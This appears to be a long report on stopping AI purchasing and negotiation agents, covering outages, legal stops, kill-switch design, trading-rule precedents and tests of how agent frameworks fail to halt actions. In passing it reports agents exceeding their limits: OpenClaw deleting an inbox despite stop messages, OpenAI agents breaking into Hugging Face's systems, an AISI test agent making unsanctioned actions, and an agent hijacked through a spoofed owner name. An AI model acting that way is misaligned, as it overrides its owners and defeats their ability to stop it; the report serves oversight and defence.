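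The error helps to show how long the problem will last. A timeout suggests an outage, and since half of OpenAI's incidents ended in under two hours, it is reasonable to hold most of the work for that long. If the model is still down after two hours, the median is little help in predicting how much longer the outage will last, because the short incidents would already be over. An error that names the model as unavailable, like the one Willison received, calls for a longer-term plan at once, since a program that treated it as temporary would keep retrying a model that no longer exists.

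Switching to a second model keeps the work going, and in an ITPro article Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises organisations to seek out alternative models. But it may also be the most dangerous choice, because the second model follows instructions written and tested for the first. Suppose the instructions allow a bid above 480 euros per thousand boxes only if the seller "offers something of real value". The first model may not have counted delivery two days earlier as real value, while the second does and raises the bid to 490. Both prices are under the limit of 500, so a hard-limit alarm doesn't go off.

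The chat history is also ambiguous. Suppose the first model wrote that 490 "might work" with 60 days to pay, and the seller now agrees to 60 days. The 490 could have been a promise or a question, and the chat record usually doesn't include the reasoning behind the message. Like the seller, the second model has only the words to go on, and because it was trained differently, it may interpret them more or less literally than the first model would. It may also fill in the same fields differently, for instance by entering a price per unit where the program expects a total.

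Models bargain differently even with clear instructions. The best model in *E-Commerce Bench* kept 21.5 percentage points more of the bargaining range than the worst. If sellers would accept as little as 460 euros per thousand boxes and the buyer's limit is 500, switching from the best to the worst of these models would raise the price by 8.60 euros per thousand, or 860 euros on an order of 100,000 boxes. That is less than a third of the loss from the wrong price table, but it would recur on every order until somebody noticed. A seller might also notice that the buyer had become easier to bargain with.

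These problems shrink if fixed code sets the numbers and the model only writes the text. They also shrink if the second model receives a short record of each side's latest proposal, the deadline and any promises made, instead of working these out from the chat. An operator should test the second model on past negotiations before it is needed. When the failure comes, the second model can begin with new, low-value negotiations while people finish the old ones. The program should never switch models by itself during a negotiation, even when the error message suggests another model by name.

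A second model can also fail at the same time as the first. In June, Anthropic's older models kept working when Fable 5 disappeared, so a replacement from the same AI supplier would have been enough, but it would not be enough in a company-wide outage. A different AI supplier is safer but no guarantee. International Business Times reports that Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok also had problems around the time of OpenAI's outage on 3 September. It gives no common cause, but one possibility is that users of the failed service all moved to its rivals at once.

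### When the stop button fails too

Some operators stop their agents through the AI supplier's dashboard. Losing the dashboard hardly matters if the model is down too, but it is more dangerous if the model keeps running. OpenAI's usage dashboards had errors for about 46 minutes on the morning of 1 December 2026 while the models kept answering, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* of that date. An operator that relied on those dashboards to monitor its agent could have lost sight of the agent while it was still working. In a separate incident later that morning, Codex users had trouble resuming existing tasks, which would be a problem for any operator whose pause depends on the AI supplier to restart the work.

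International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* describes an outage on 11 November that affected logins for about 10 hours. A person who had to log in to press a stop button might have been locked out while an agent with its own access key kept running. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* traces an earlier outage of about three and a half hours to maintenance on one database. The service that checked the identity of users and internal services across the whole company relied on that database, and up to 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. A stop command that has to pass the same check could also fail. Neither article reports that anyone was locked out of a stop button while an agent kept running.

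In IT Brew's article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent an identity on the cloud platform where it runs and cancelling its access there when necessary. This works well against a misbehaving agent but poorly when the platform itself has failed. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, suggests credentials that expire after a set time. If a person or a separate program has to renew the agent's access to the operator's mail system every hour, withholding renewal will stop the agent within the hour even if no stop button works. The people who may have to withdraw proposals then need their own login, because the agent's will have expired.

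An operator can only find out whether its stop mechanism works without the AI supplier by testing it. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals cited by ITPro, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The survey comes from Kiteworks, which sells security software, and covers agents of every kind, not only negotiation agents.

### Legal reasons to stop

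A legal problem often concerns one counterparty, one product or one kind of data, and the agent can keep working on the rest, so the first step is to establish exactly what has to stop. The most instructive court order so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an agent that logs into users' Amazon accounts and starts purchases for them. Amazon sued in November 2025. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, which applies until the case is decided. She barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, and ordered it to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

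On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the court based its decision on how Comet works. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law, and it limited this conclusion to the facts of the case.

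The appeals court turned down a further request from Amazon on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 21 September 2026). A judge cut parts of the complaint but let the claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026).

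The ruling of 4 August is less reassuring for the operator of a negotiation agent than it was for Perplexity. An operator that sends its agent into a seller's ordering portal is itself the user, and its servers may well contact the seller's directly. In an earlier case against Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw permission even from a company whose users have shared their passwords with it. Continuing after a cease-and-desist letter then counts as unauthorised access. Such a letter is therefore a good reason to stop using the agent with that counterparty immediately, before any court rules.

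Sometimes the agent will see an objection to its access before any person does. On 20 September Amazon began to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and told users in a pop-up that access by an unauthorised agent broke its conditions of use. A negotiation agent that meets a notice like this should stop and pass it to a person. If it finds a way round the notice, the operator will be in a worse legal position.

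An operator under a similar order to destroy data might have to delete the records that show which proposals are open, even though it may have a separate duty to keep them as evidence. A lawyer should settle this with the court before anybody deletes anything.

Other legal problems call for different stops. If a counterparty appears on a sanctions list, the operator generally has to stop dealing with it and with the companies it controls. The stop also has to cover the purchasing system, because paying for a deal already made may be illegal. If the agent has passed one seller's confidential price to a rival, this can create a competition law problem. Pausing every negotiation for that product is then safer than pausing only the one where someone noticed the leak. A lawyer should read any explanation before the operator sends it, in case it reveals more confidential information.

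A privacy complaint may require the operator to stop a flow of data rather than the negotiation itself. *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says* (Kim, 2026) describes a proposed class action in which users claim that Comet collected their browsing histories and sent them to Perplexity even after they had opted out. No court had ruled on the claim at the time of the report. If a sales representative made a similar complaint about a negotiation agent, the operator could stop sending that person's messages to the AI supplier and let a human buyer finish the negotiation.

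The operator may also find that nobody with the right to do so ever authorised the agent to negotiate for a certain product, or a seller may ask whether the agent can bind the company. In either case, a person should pause the negotiation and promptly tell the seller who can approve a deal. Silence is risky because a court may hold a business to what it let others believe about its agent's authority.

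### A counterparty in trouble

If a seller becomes insolvent, the operator should pause negotiations with that seller and withhold any advance payments. The manager who has been answering the agent may no longer have the power to agree to anything, so a person has to find out who does. Even a confirmed deal is uncertain. US bankruptcy law, for example, lets an insolvent company reject, with the court's approval, many contracts that neither side has fully performed. The buyer may then need to get boxes from another seller.

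A hijacked account is harder to notice because the messages come from the right address. Typical signs are new bank details, sudden urgency or a change in writing style partway through a negotiation. The operator should hold every proposal to that counterparty and call someone there on a number it already had. Sending a withdrawal to the hijacked mailbox is not enough, because the intruder may delete it before the counterparty reads it.

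## How much to stop, and who may order it

An operator has reason to stop negotiating with one supplier if a mailbox has been hijacked, and to stop everything that uses a price table if the table is wrong. At 14:06 in the running example, the operator knows that something has gone wrong but must decide how much to stop before it knows the cause. Somebody on duty needs the authority to make that decision. Little research covers these choices for negotiation agents, so most of the evidence comes from electronic trading, official guidance on agents in general, and the rules for older machines such as escalators and aircraft.

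### From one proposal to everything

A narrow stop disturbs less business, but the operator has to know more before it can use one.

| Scope of the stop | When it fits | What the operator must know first |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal | A single odd bid | That other proposals don't share the fault |
| One counterparty | A hijacked mailbox, insolvency or sanctions | Every company, address and account the counterparty uses |
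| One product category | A wrong price table or a jump in market prices | Which products depend on the faulty data |
| One channel | A breach or fault in email, chat or a portal | Which negotiations use it, and whether the agent can switch to another |
| One agent version | A bad change to the model or its instructions | Which version wrote each message, and whether the older version is sound |
| Everything | An unknown cause, or an intruder using the agent's access | Only that something is wrong |

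Each narrow stop can miss part of the problem. Holding the one bid that set off the alarm does not stop the other 55 faulty proposals. Closing the email channel achieves little if the agent can continue the same negotiation through the supplier's portal. In the running example, restoring last month's version of the agent would change nothing, because it would read the same wrong table.

Labeling each proposal with its counterparty, product, channel, agent version and price table makes narrow stops practical. A person can then sort the flagged proposals and see almost at once that they share, for example, a price table. Without the labels, somebody has to open the negotiations one by one while the agent keeps bidding.

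Some faults can't be contained by a narrow stop. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint paper by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's identity. If the operator stopped the agent for only one supplier or product, the attacker could keep using it for the rest.

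AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, chose a wide stop in an incident in July 2026. Its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent in one test run had proposed a malicious change to a public software project, and they stopped all related tests, not only that run. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes what appears to be the same episode and reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, so the problem went well beyond the run that revealed it.

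### What a wide stop costs

Suppose pausing one negotiation costs 20 euros an hour in late orders and staff time. Pausing all 400 costs 8,000 euros an hour, and pausing only the 120 for packaging costs 2,400. At 14:06 nobody knows that the fault affects only packaging, and finding out takes five more minutes.

If the agent keeps running during those five minutes, it will send 30 more faulty bids. Suppliers had accepted six of the 36 faulty bids sent by 14:06. At that rate, five of the 30 would become deals and the operator would overpay by 15,000 euros. Pausing everything for five minutes costs 667 euros. The operator should therefore stop everything at 14:06 and release the 280 other negotiations at 14:11. The saving is probably larger than this estimate, since suppliers had at most six minutes to answer and more might have accepted later.

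The choice is the same whether the search for the cause takes five minutes or ten. A minute of full stop costs 133 euros and a minute of faulty bidding costs 3,000, a ratio of 22.5 to 1. Changing other inputs can reverse the choice, and the table varies them one at a time.

| Assumption | Value in the example | A wide stop costs more than it saves if the value is |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty proposals sent per minute | 6 | below 0.27 |
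| Share that become deals | 1 in 6 | below 1 in 135 |
| Overpayment per deal (euros) | 3,000 | below 133 |
| Cost of a pause per negotiation per hour (euros) | 20 | above 450 |
| Chance that the fault is real | 100% | below 4.4% |
| Delay in releasing the other 280 after 14:11 | None | above 2 hours 34 minutes |

Several of these reversals could happen in practice. If a person confirms every deal and reliably catches wrong prices, almost none of the 30 proposals become deals, and the operator has time to look for the cause first. A pause may also cost far more than 20 euros an hour when a seller's agent competes for automated customers, because they tend to take the first proposal they receive.

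A slow restart is perhaps the most likely reason for a wide stop to go wrong. Suppose every full stop lasts an hour because several managers have to approve the restart. Each stop then costs 8,000 euros, even if the alarm was false. Waiting five minutes for a diagnosis costs nothing if the alarm was false, but if the fault is real, it costs 15,000 euros in overpayments plus 2,200 euros for pausing packaging for the rest of the hour. The wide stop is then worthwhile only if the chance of a real fault is above 47%, compared with 4.4% when the operator can lift the stop after five minutes. An operator that can release sound negotiations quickly can therefore justify stopping them on much weaker evidence.

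The calculation also leaves out any costs that continue after the pause ends. Perez gives the example of a wide stop, the US government's six-month halt to deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. A court blocked the order, partly because the order treated every rig as being as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government issued a second order with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A five-minute pause in buying boxes is much smaller, but if the agent repeatedly goes silent without explanation, suppliers may start offering their best prices to other buyers.

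### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, looked for the cause of a fault while its system kept trading. An October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, describes what happened.

On 1 August 2012, Knight's order router, the program that sent its orders to the exchanges, received 212 small orders from retail customers. Over about 45 minutes it sent millions of orders in response and traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

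Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching that day. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, they started the old function. The function no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.

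From about 8 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error and named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The firm had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but exceeding it did not stop the router.

Technology staff tried to find and fix the problem during live trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders on those servers then started the old function too, which made the losses worse.

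Stopping the eighth server would have been enough, but the staff didn't know that. They could have stopped all eight without diagnosing the fault. The same mistake is easy to make with a negotiation agent. If odd bids appear on the day of an update, somebody may restore the previous version and let the agent keep running, when the fault is actually in the price table.

### What trading rules require

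The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which it adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. Brokers must manage those controls themselves. An operator that followed the same principle would run its own check on its outgoing proposals instead of relying on the AI supplier's.

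EU Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that uses trading algorithms to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This kind of labelling makes a narrow stop possible. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach somebody who does.

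These rules are the best-documented precedent for stopping an automated agent that deals with outsiders, but the analogy is limited because a proposal is harder to withdraw than an exchange order. An exchange keeps unexecuted orders in its own book, so nobody can trade against an order once the exchange cancels it. Proposals sit in suppliers' inboxes with no central book, so the operator has to write to each supplier, and some may accept before they read the message.

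Stock orders also have fixed fields for price and quantity, while an agent can make a promise in the middle of a sentence. Many stock orders trade almost at once, whereas a supplier may take days to answer, which gives the operator more time to withdraw a bad proposal but also leaves it open for longer. The analogy is closer when both sides negotiate on a platform that stores all live proposals, since the platform could cancel them centrally if its rules allowed.

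### Who may stop and who may restart

Stopping should need less permission than restarting because a mistaken stop usually costs less than a mistaken restart. In the running example, a needless full stop costs 133 euros a minute, while restarting with the wrong table still in place costs 3,000.

Aviation regulators worked this way in March 2019, when China, the European Union and the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of one another after two crashes. Perez points out that the American order came before any finding of cause. Returning the aircraft to service took much more, including new software, new pilot training and a regulator's approval. The order set no date for the return and did not require the accident investigation to finish first. Similarly, an operator could restart its packaging negotiations after a second person has checked the corrected table, even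 if nobody yet knows who uploaded the wrong one.

The more harm a needless stop can do, the fewer people should be allowed to order one. Anyone may press the emergency button on an escalator. In California's refineries, where an abrupt shutdown can cause an accident, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Pausing a negotiation agent is closer to stopping an escalator, so every buyer who works with the agent should be able to do it without asking a manager. A kill switch that may erase records or cut off incoming replies is closer to a refinery shutdown, so only trained staff should use it, and one of them should always be on duty.

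People don't always use an available stop button. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a Boston-area station and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, it stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents can't show that the campaign made the difference, but they are a reason to practise stops with staff and tell them that nobody will get into trouble for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

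Open access also makes misuse more likely. One British rail company recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. A business can guard against misuse more easily than a railway because it can record which employee pressed the button and why.

The agent also has to make sure that a stop order comes from an employee. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A supplier might try something similar to stop a buyer's agent shortly before a deadline. Staff should give the stop order through a separate control that checks their identity, and the agent should never accept one from the negotiation chat.

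Restarting requires approval from someone who understands the fault and has authority over the limits, such as the head of purchasing. The person who made the faulty change shouldn't approve the restart alone. Neither should anyone whose bonus depends on the number of deals, because they might be tempted to accept a hasty explanation.

### When a machine may stop the agent

The alarm in the running example sounded at 14:05, and a person ordered the stop at 14:06. The agent sent six faulty bids in that minute, enough to cause one bad deal on average, with an overpayment of 3,000 euros. At night the delay would be much longer. At six bids a minute, the agent could send a faulty bid in all 120 packaging negotiations within twenty minutes, perhaps before an employee at home had opened a laptop.

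AI companies are moving towards automatic stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI overhauled its response system after its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The six-agency paper recommends monitoring that can trigger a pause and rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. It also recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. This helps when a supplier's message is ambiguous, but not when the price table is wrong, because the agent has no reason to doubt the table.

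ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports cautious advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on the related question of which defensive actions a business should let AI take by itself. The NCSC suggests starting with the lowest-risk actions, which often means advising a person instead of changing a system. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, warned that more research is needed on how to prove that a supposedly low-risk action really is low-risk.

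By that standard, a short pause is a good candidate for automation because a person can lift it and it does little harm in the first few minutes. Withdrawing a proposal is poorly suited to automation because the operator cannot make a supplier forget the withdrawal. A person should also approve any restart, since the alarm may have stopped only because the agent is no longer sending anything. If an automatic pause begins, the system should call a person immediately and keep calling until somebody answers.

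The machine should also stop the agent if the monitoring program stops reporting. A program that checks proposals may send no alerts because all is well or because it has crashed, so it should send a regular message to show that it is still working. If the message doesn't arrive, the operator's system should hold every proposal. Perez quotes a similar rule from the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway. Staff placed small explosive charges on the track to warn approaching drivers, and a driver who heard the explosion but saw no further signal had to treat that as a sign of danger.

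### Official guidance

The six-agency paper is the most detailed official guidance on controlling agents. NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) dates it to 1 May 2026. The six-agency paper recommends that people be able to watch an agent and interrupt it during a task, and that a human approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

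Businesses should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to the paper. Buying cheap, frequently replaced goods might qualify, but committing to one supplier for five years probably would not. The paper covers cyber security in general and doesn't discuss what happens to proposals that an outside party can still accept after the agent has stopped.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC's own, shorter advice tells businesses to decide, before they deploy an agent, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. For a negotiation agent, these people might be purchasing, IT, legal and security staff. The operator should also write down what happens when they disagree. If the head of purchasing wants the agent running and a security officer wants it stopped, the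 agent should stay stopped until they settle the matter.

On 20 August 2026 the NCSC followed with interim advice, which will eventually be replaced by formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants businesses to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the AI process may not be enough, so they may also need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends real-time monitoring and named individuals or groups responsible for the agent. It also suggests that businesses may want to run agents only during office hours at first, when more people are watching, and allow night and weekend work only after the controls have proved effective.

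In the running example, that would hold back the 20 faulty bids in the queue only if the queue sits behind the same network connection. It could also block the operator's withdrawals.

### Legal duties to provide a stop

None of this guidance is binding, but the EU AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk systems. Once it applies, Article 14 will require providers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt them in a safe state. Article 26 requires businesses that use such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents certain risks.

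Most purchasing agents probably fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric identification, education, hiring, individuals' credit scores, policing and the courts, but not buying goods from other businesses. An agent that negotiated employees' pay or assessed individual borrowers could count as high-risk, so an operator should check again whenever it gives the agent a new kind of work.

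Article 14 wouldn't settle the harder questions anyway. Perez notes that it doesn't specify who may order a stop, what evidence they need, or what counts as a safe state. Switching off a negotiation agent may not put it in a safe state, because its offers stay open.

A machine can still be dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes alone could not hold it, and the air brakes needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Regulators later wrote rules on securing stopped trains. Similarly, an operator who stops a negotiation agent has to check which of its tasks someone must continue, such as reading acceptances of its offers.

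Perez surveyed forty instruments on AI governance, including laws and company policies, from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The survey covers instruments written for AI, so it leaves out the powers courts and regulators already have under other laws. A purchasing business is more likely to encounter those powers, for example through an injunction or sanctions.

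### How often anybody stops a harmful system

Perez also studied about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Two language models from different companies independently classified each case under rules fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 cases kept in the analysis, about 80% involved no stop. Stops were more common with more autonomous systems.

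The study looked at what was missing in cases where somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did. With informational, economic and social harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, it was mostly legal or institutional authority. With physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly the technical ability to stop. A negotiation agent that overpays is an agentic system that causes economic harm, so both findings are relevant. The operator normally has clear authority over its own agent, which suggests that the technical ability to stop it deserves more attention, but authority can still be unclear inside the company or between the operator and the AI supplier.

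The study is better evidence that people often leave harmful systems running than of how a particular operator's stop button would perform. Its 80% figure is not a failure rate for stop controls, because the database collects cases in which something went wrong, and a stop that prevented all harm would often leave nothing to report. Many of the cases also involved deepfakes or biased scores, where there may be no running agent to halt. Using two models makes random coding errors easier to spot, but both could make the same mistake when a news story is vague. Whether someone could have stopped a system is also partly a guess about events that never happened.

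## Halting outgoing messages

When someone orders a stop at 14:06 in the running example, 40 proposals are queued and the agent is still drafting more. The operator can intervene at several places between the model and the supplier's inbox, from telling the model to stop to cutting the network connection. Some of these interventions stop messages within seconds, while others let faulty bids go out for another ten minutes or more. The evidence comes from agents in general and from the documentation of email and login products, so applying it to negotiation agents takes some inference.

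### From the model's decision to the supplier's inbox

The model can't send anything by itself. To bid 530 euros for a thousand boxes, it writes a tool request containing the supplier's address and the text of the message. The program around the model reads the request and puts the message in a queue. A sending program takes the message from the queue and passes it to the operator's mail server, which transfers it to the supplier's mail server. The supplier's server puts it in a mailbox.

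In *How the client transfers mail*, Bernstein describes the transfer between mail servers as a handover of responsibility. At first the sending side must deliver the message or report that it couldn't. It sends the addresses, the text and a marker for the end of the text, and the receiving server replies with the code 250 if it accepts. The message is then the receiving server's responsibility, even if it takes some time to appear in the mailbox. An operator may therefore be unable to stop an email that nobody at the supplier could have seen yet.

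*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives handing over an email for delivery as an example of a commit point. The table marks the commit point for each of the usual channels. Only the email entry is based on published descriptions of how the channel works.

| Channel | Commit point | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The supplier's mail server accepts the message | A hosted mail service may not let the operator delete a message that is waiting to go out |
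| Supplier portal | The portal accepts the submitted form | The supplier may be able to see saved drafts |
| Direct connection between systems | The supplier's system accepts the request | The same system may accept the bid automatically within a second |
| Chat | The words appear on the counterparty's screen | Text that appears as the model writes it commits a few words at a time |

An operator using a hosted mail service may be unable to stop a message after passing it to that service. A mail server that can't reach the supplier usually keeps trying, often for days, so a bid sent at 14:03 could arrive the next morning unless someone also clears the mail server's queue.

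Some portals let a buyer cancel a submitted bid until a deadline. If the supplier can't prevent the cancellation, the commit point moves to the deadline, although the supplier may already have seen the price. In a chat, the operator can delay the commit point by holding each message until it is complete. Otherwise the supplier may read "we can go to 530" before the full sentence has been checked.

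On any of these channels, the connection can fail after the message arrives but before the confirmation comes back. The operator then doesn't know whether the supplier has the bid. The operator should count the bid as open, because a supplier can accept a bid that the operator's records show as failed.

### Why recalling an email rarely works

Outlook's recall button can't retrieve a message sent to another company. According to Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email*, it works only if the sender and the recipient both have Microsoft 365 work or school accounts in the same organisation and the recipient hasn't opened the message. Recall removes the message from the recipient's mailbox, and an organisation can do that only to its own mailboxes. A supplier is almost always another company, so none of the 36 faulty bids that suppliers have received by 14:06 could be recalled.

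The "undo send" option in Outlook.com holds each message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, so the user can cancel it in that time without having to recall it from the recipient.

An operator can build the same delay into its agent. A 30-second delay would have left three of the 36 faulty bids sent by 14:06 still unsent at that time, and a five-minute delay would have left 30. Human suppliers often take hours to reply, so they would hardly notice either delay, but five minutes is probably too long when negotiating with another agent.

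### Where a stop can act

The table compares six places to intervene, at the running example's rate of six faulty bids a minute.

| Where the stop acts | Delay | Faulty bids that can still leave | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Until the model next reads its messages | No limit | The model may lose the instruction or not follow it |
| Cancelling the run | Usually seconds | The 20 in the queue and any being sent | Other programs finish work they have already received |
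| Revoking credentials | Until existing credentials expire | Up to 60 with a ten-minute credential | The queue may use credentials of its own |
| Pausing the queue | Almost none | Any that the sending program has already taken out | Messages that never enter the queue |
| Outbound gate | Up to five seconds if it checks that often | About half a bid | Messages that don't pass the gate |
| Blocking the network | Usually seconds | Any already on a mail server outside the block | It also blocks withdrawals and incoming replies |

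The figures for credentials and the gate are the delay multiplied by the rate of faulty bids. A gate that checks a stop flag, a shared setting that controls whether the agent may send, every five seconds is at most five seconds late. That longest delay lets through half a faulty bid on average. If the stop order comes at a random moment, the average is a quarter of a bid, or one faulty bid in every four stops. A ten-minute credential lets through 60 faulty bids if it was issued just before the stop, and 30 on average. Since about one faulty bid in six became a deal, at a cost of 3,000 euros each, the longest delay costs an average of about 250 euros with the flag and 30,000 euros with the credential.

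### Telling the model to stop

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other services, began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The program then made room by compressing the earlier conversation, which is called compaction, and lost her instruction.

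Yue noticed and wrote to the agent from her phone. Her screenshots show that she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to delete old mail. It had deleted hundreds of emails by the time she ran to the computer and ended its processes by hand, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

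OpenClaw had a working stop command. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* (2026) reports that the word "stop" on its own would apparently have ended the run, and that Yue tried several variations but never that word alone. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) support this explanation, since the version released just after her post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her orders among those phrases. By default, any other message sent during a run reaches the model only when the current step ends, and the model then has to interpret it.

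The press reports all depend on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer mentions the possibility that none of it was real. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports two orders to stop, while the screenshots show three. The release notes confirm that her phrases were missing from the list but not what happened to her inbox.

A negotiation agent could fail in both ways. Its instructions may include "ask before going above 500 euros", and after weeks of messages with a supplier, compaction may drop that line. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenClaw can keep rules in a file that survives compaction, which protects an instruction from loss but doesn't make the model follow it. A list of stop phrases is more reliable because ordinary code checks it, but it fails when an anxious person types something slightly different. Two minutes passed between Yue's first order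 and her last, enough for 12 faulty bids in the running example. With a button, she wouldn't have had to find the right words.

### Cancelling the run

Most software for building agents has a command to cancel a run, which is one execution of the agent's program. Cancelling often works as a request that the program has to handle. *A remote control for your agents* (2026), a post by Restate, which sells such software, explains that a cancellation reaches the agent's code as an exception, the same kind of signal that reports an error. The code can catch the exception and clean up before ending.

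Letting a cancelled run clean up before it ends is useful if cleaning up means saving a half-written record. But code that retries after every error may treat the cancellation as a network problem and send the bid anyway. The cleanup code may also message suppliers itself, for instance to undo an earlier step. Pausing suits an operator who expects to resume, because Restate's pause command lets a run continue later from the same point, whereas a cancelled run ends for good.

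Khan's *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, is the most detailed study of whether such commands work. Khan also wrote the gate that the paper proposes as a remedy. The study tested six frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. The test workflows were tiny and contained no language model, and a log recorded exactly when each action happened. Khan checked for four failures.

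An action can still go ahead during a pause. Suppose the agent asks a manager to approve a bid to one supplier and, in the same step, sends a bid to another. The framework pauses only the part that is waiting for approval, so the second bid goes out even if the manager later rejects the whole step.

An action can also happen twice. Some frameworks rerun a step from its beginning after the manager answers an approval request. If the agent sent a bid earlier in that step, the supplier gets the bid again.

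In the other failures, an action finishes too late. The operator cancels the run or a time limit expires, and the framework reports that the work has stopped, but a tool that was already running still sends its message.

| Framework | Acts during a pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
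| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and reports the expiry only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Python frameworks failed to cancel the tool when it ran on a worker thread, a separate strand of the program that the framework can't interrupt. Three of them cancelled the same tool cleanly when it ran in an interruptible form. LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, couldn't cleanly cancel even the interruptible form. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan added an external one.

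Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to see how far the failure during a pause extends. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request went ahead, but none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. The pause therefore takes effect only after the current step has finished.

### How often a pause fails in practice

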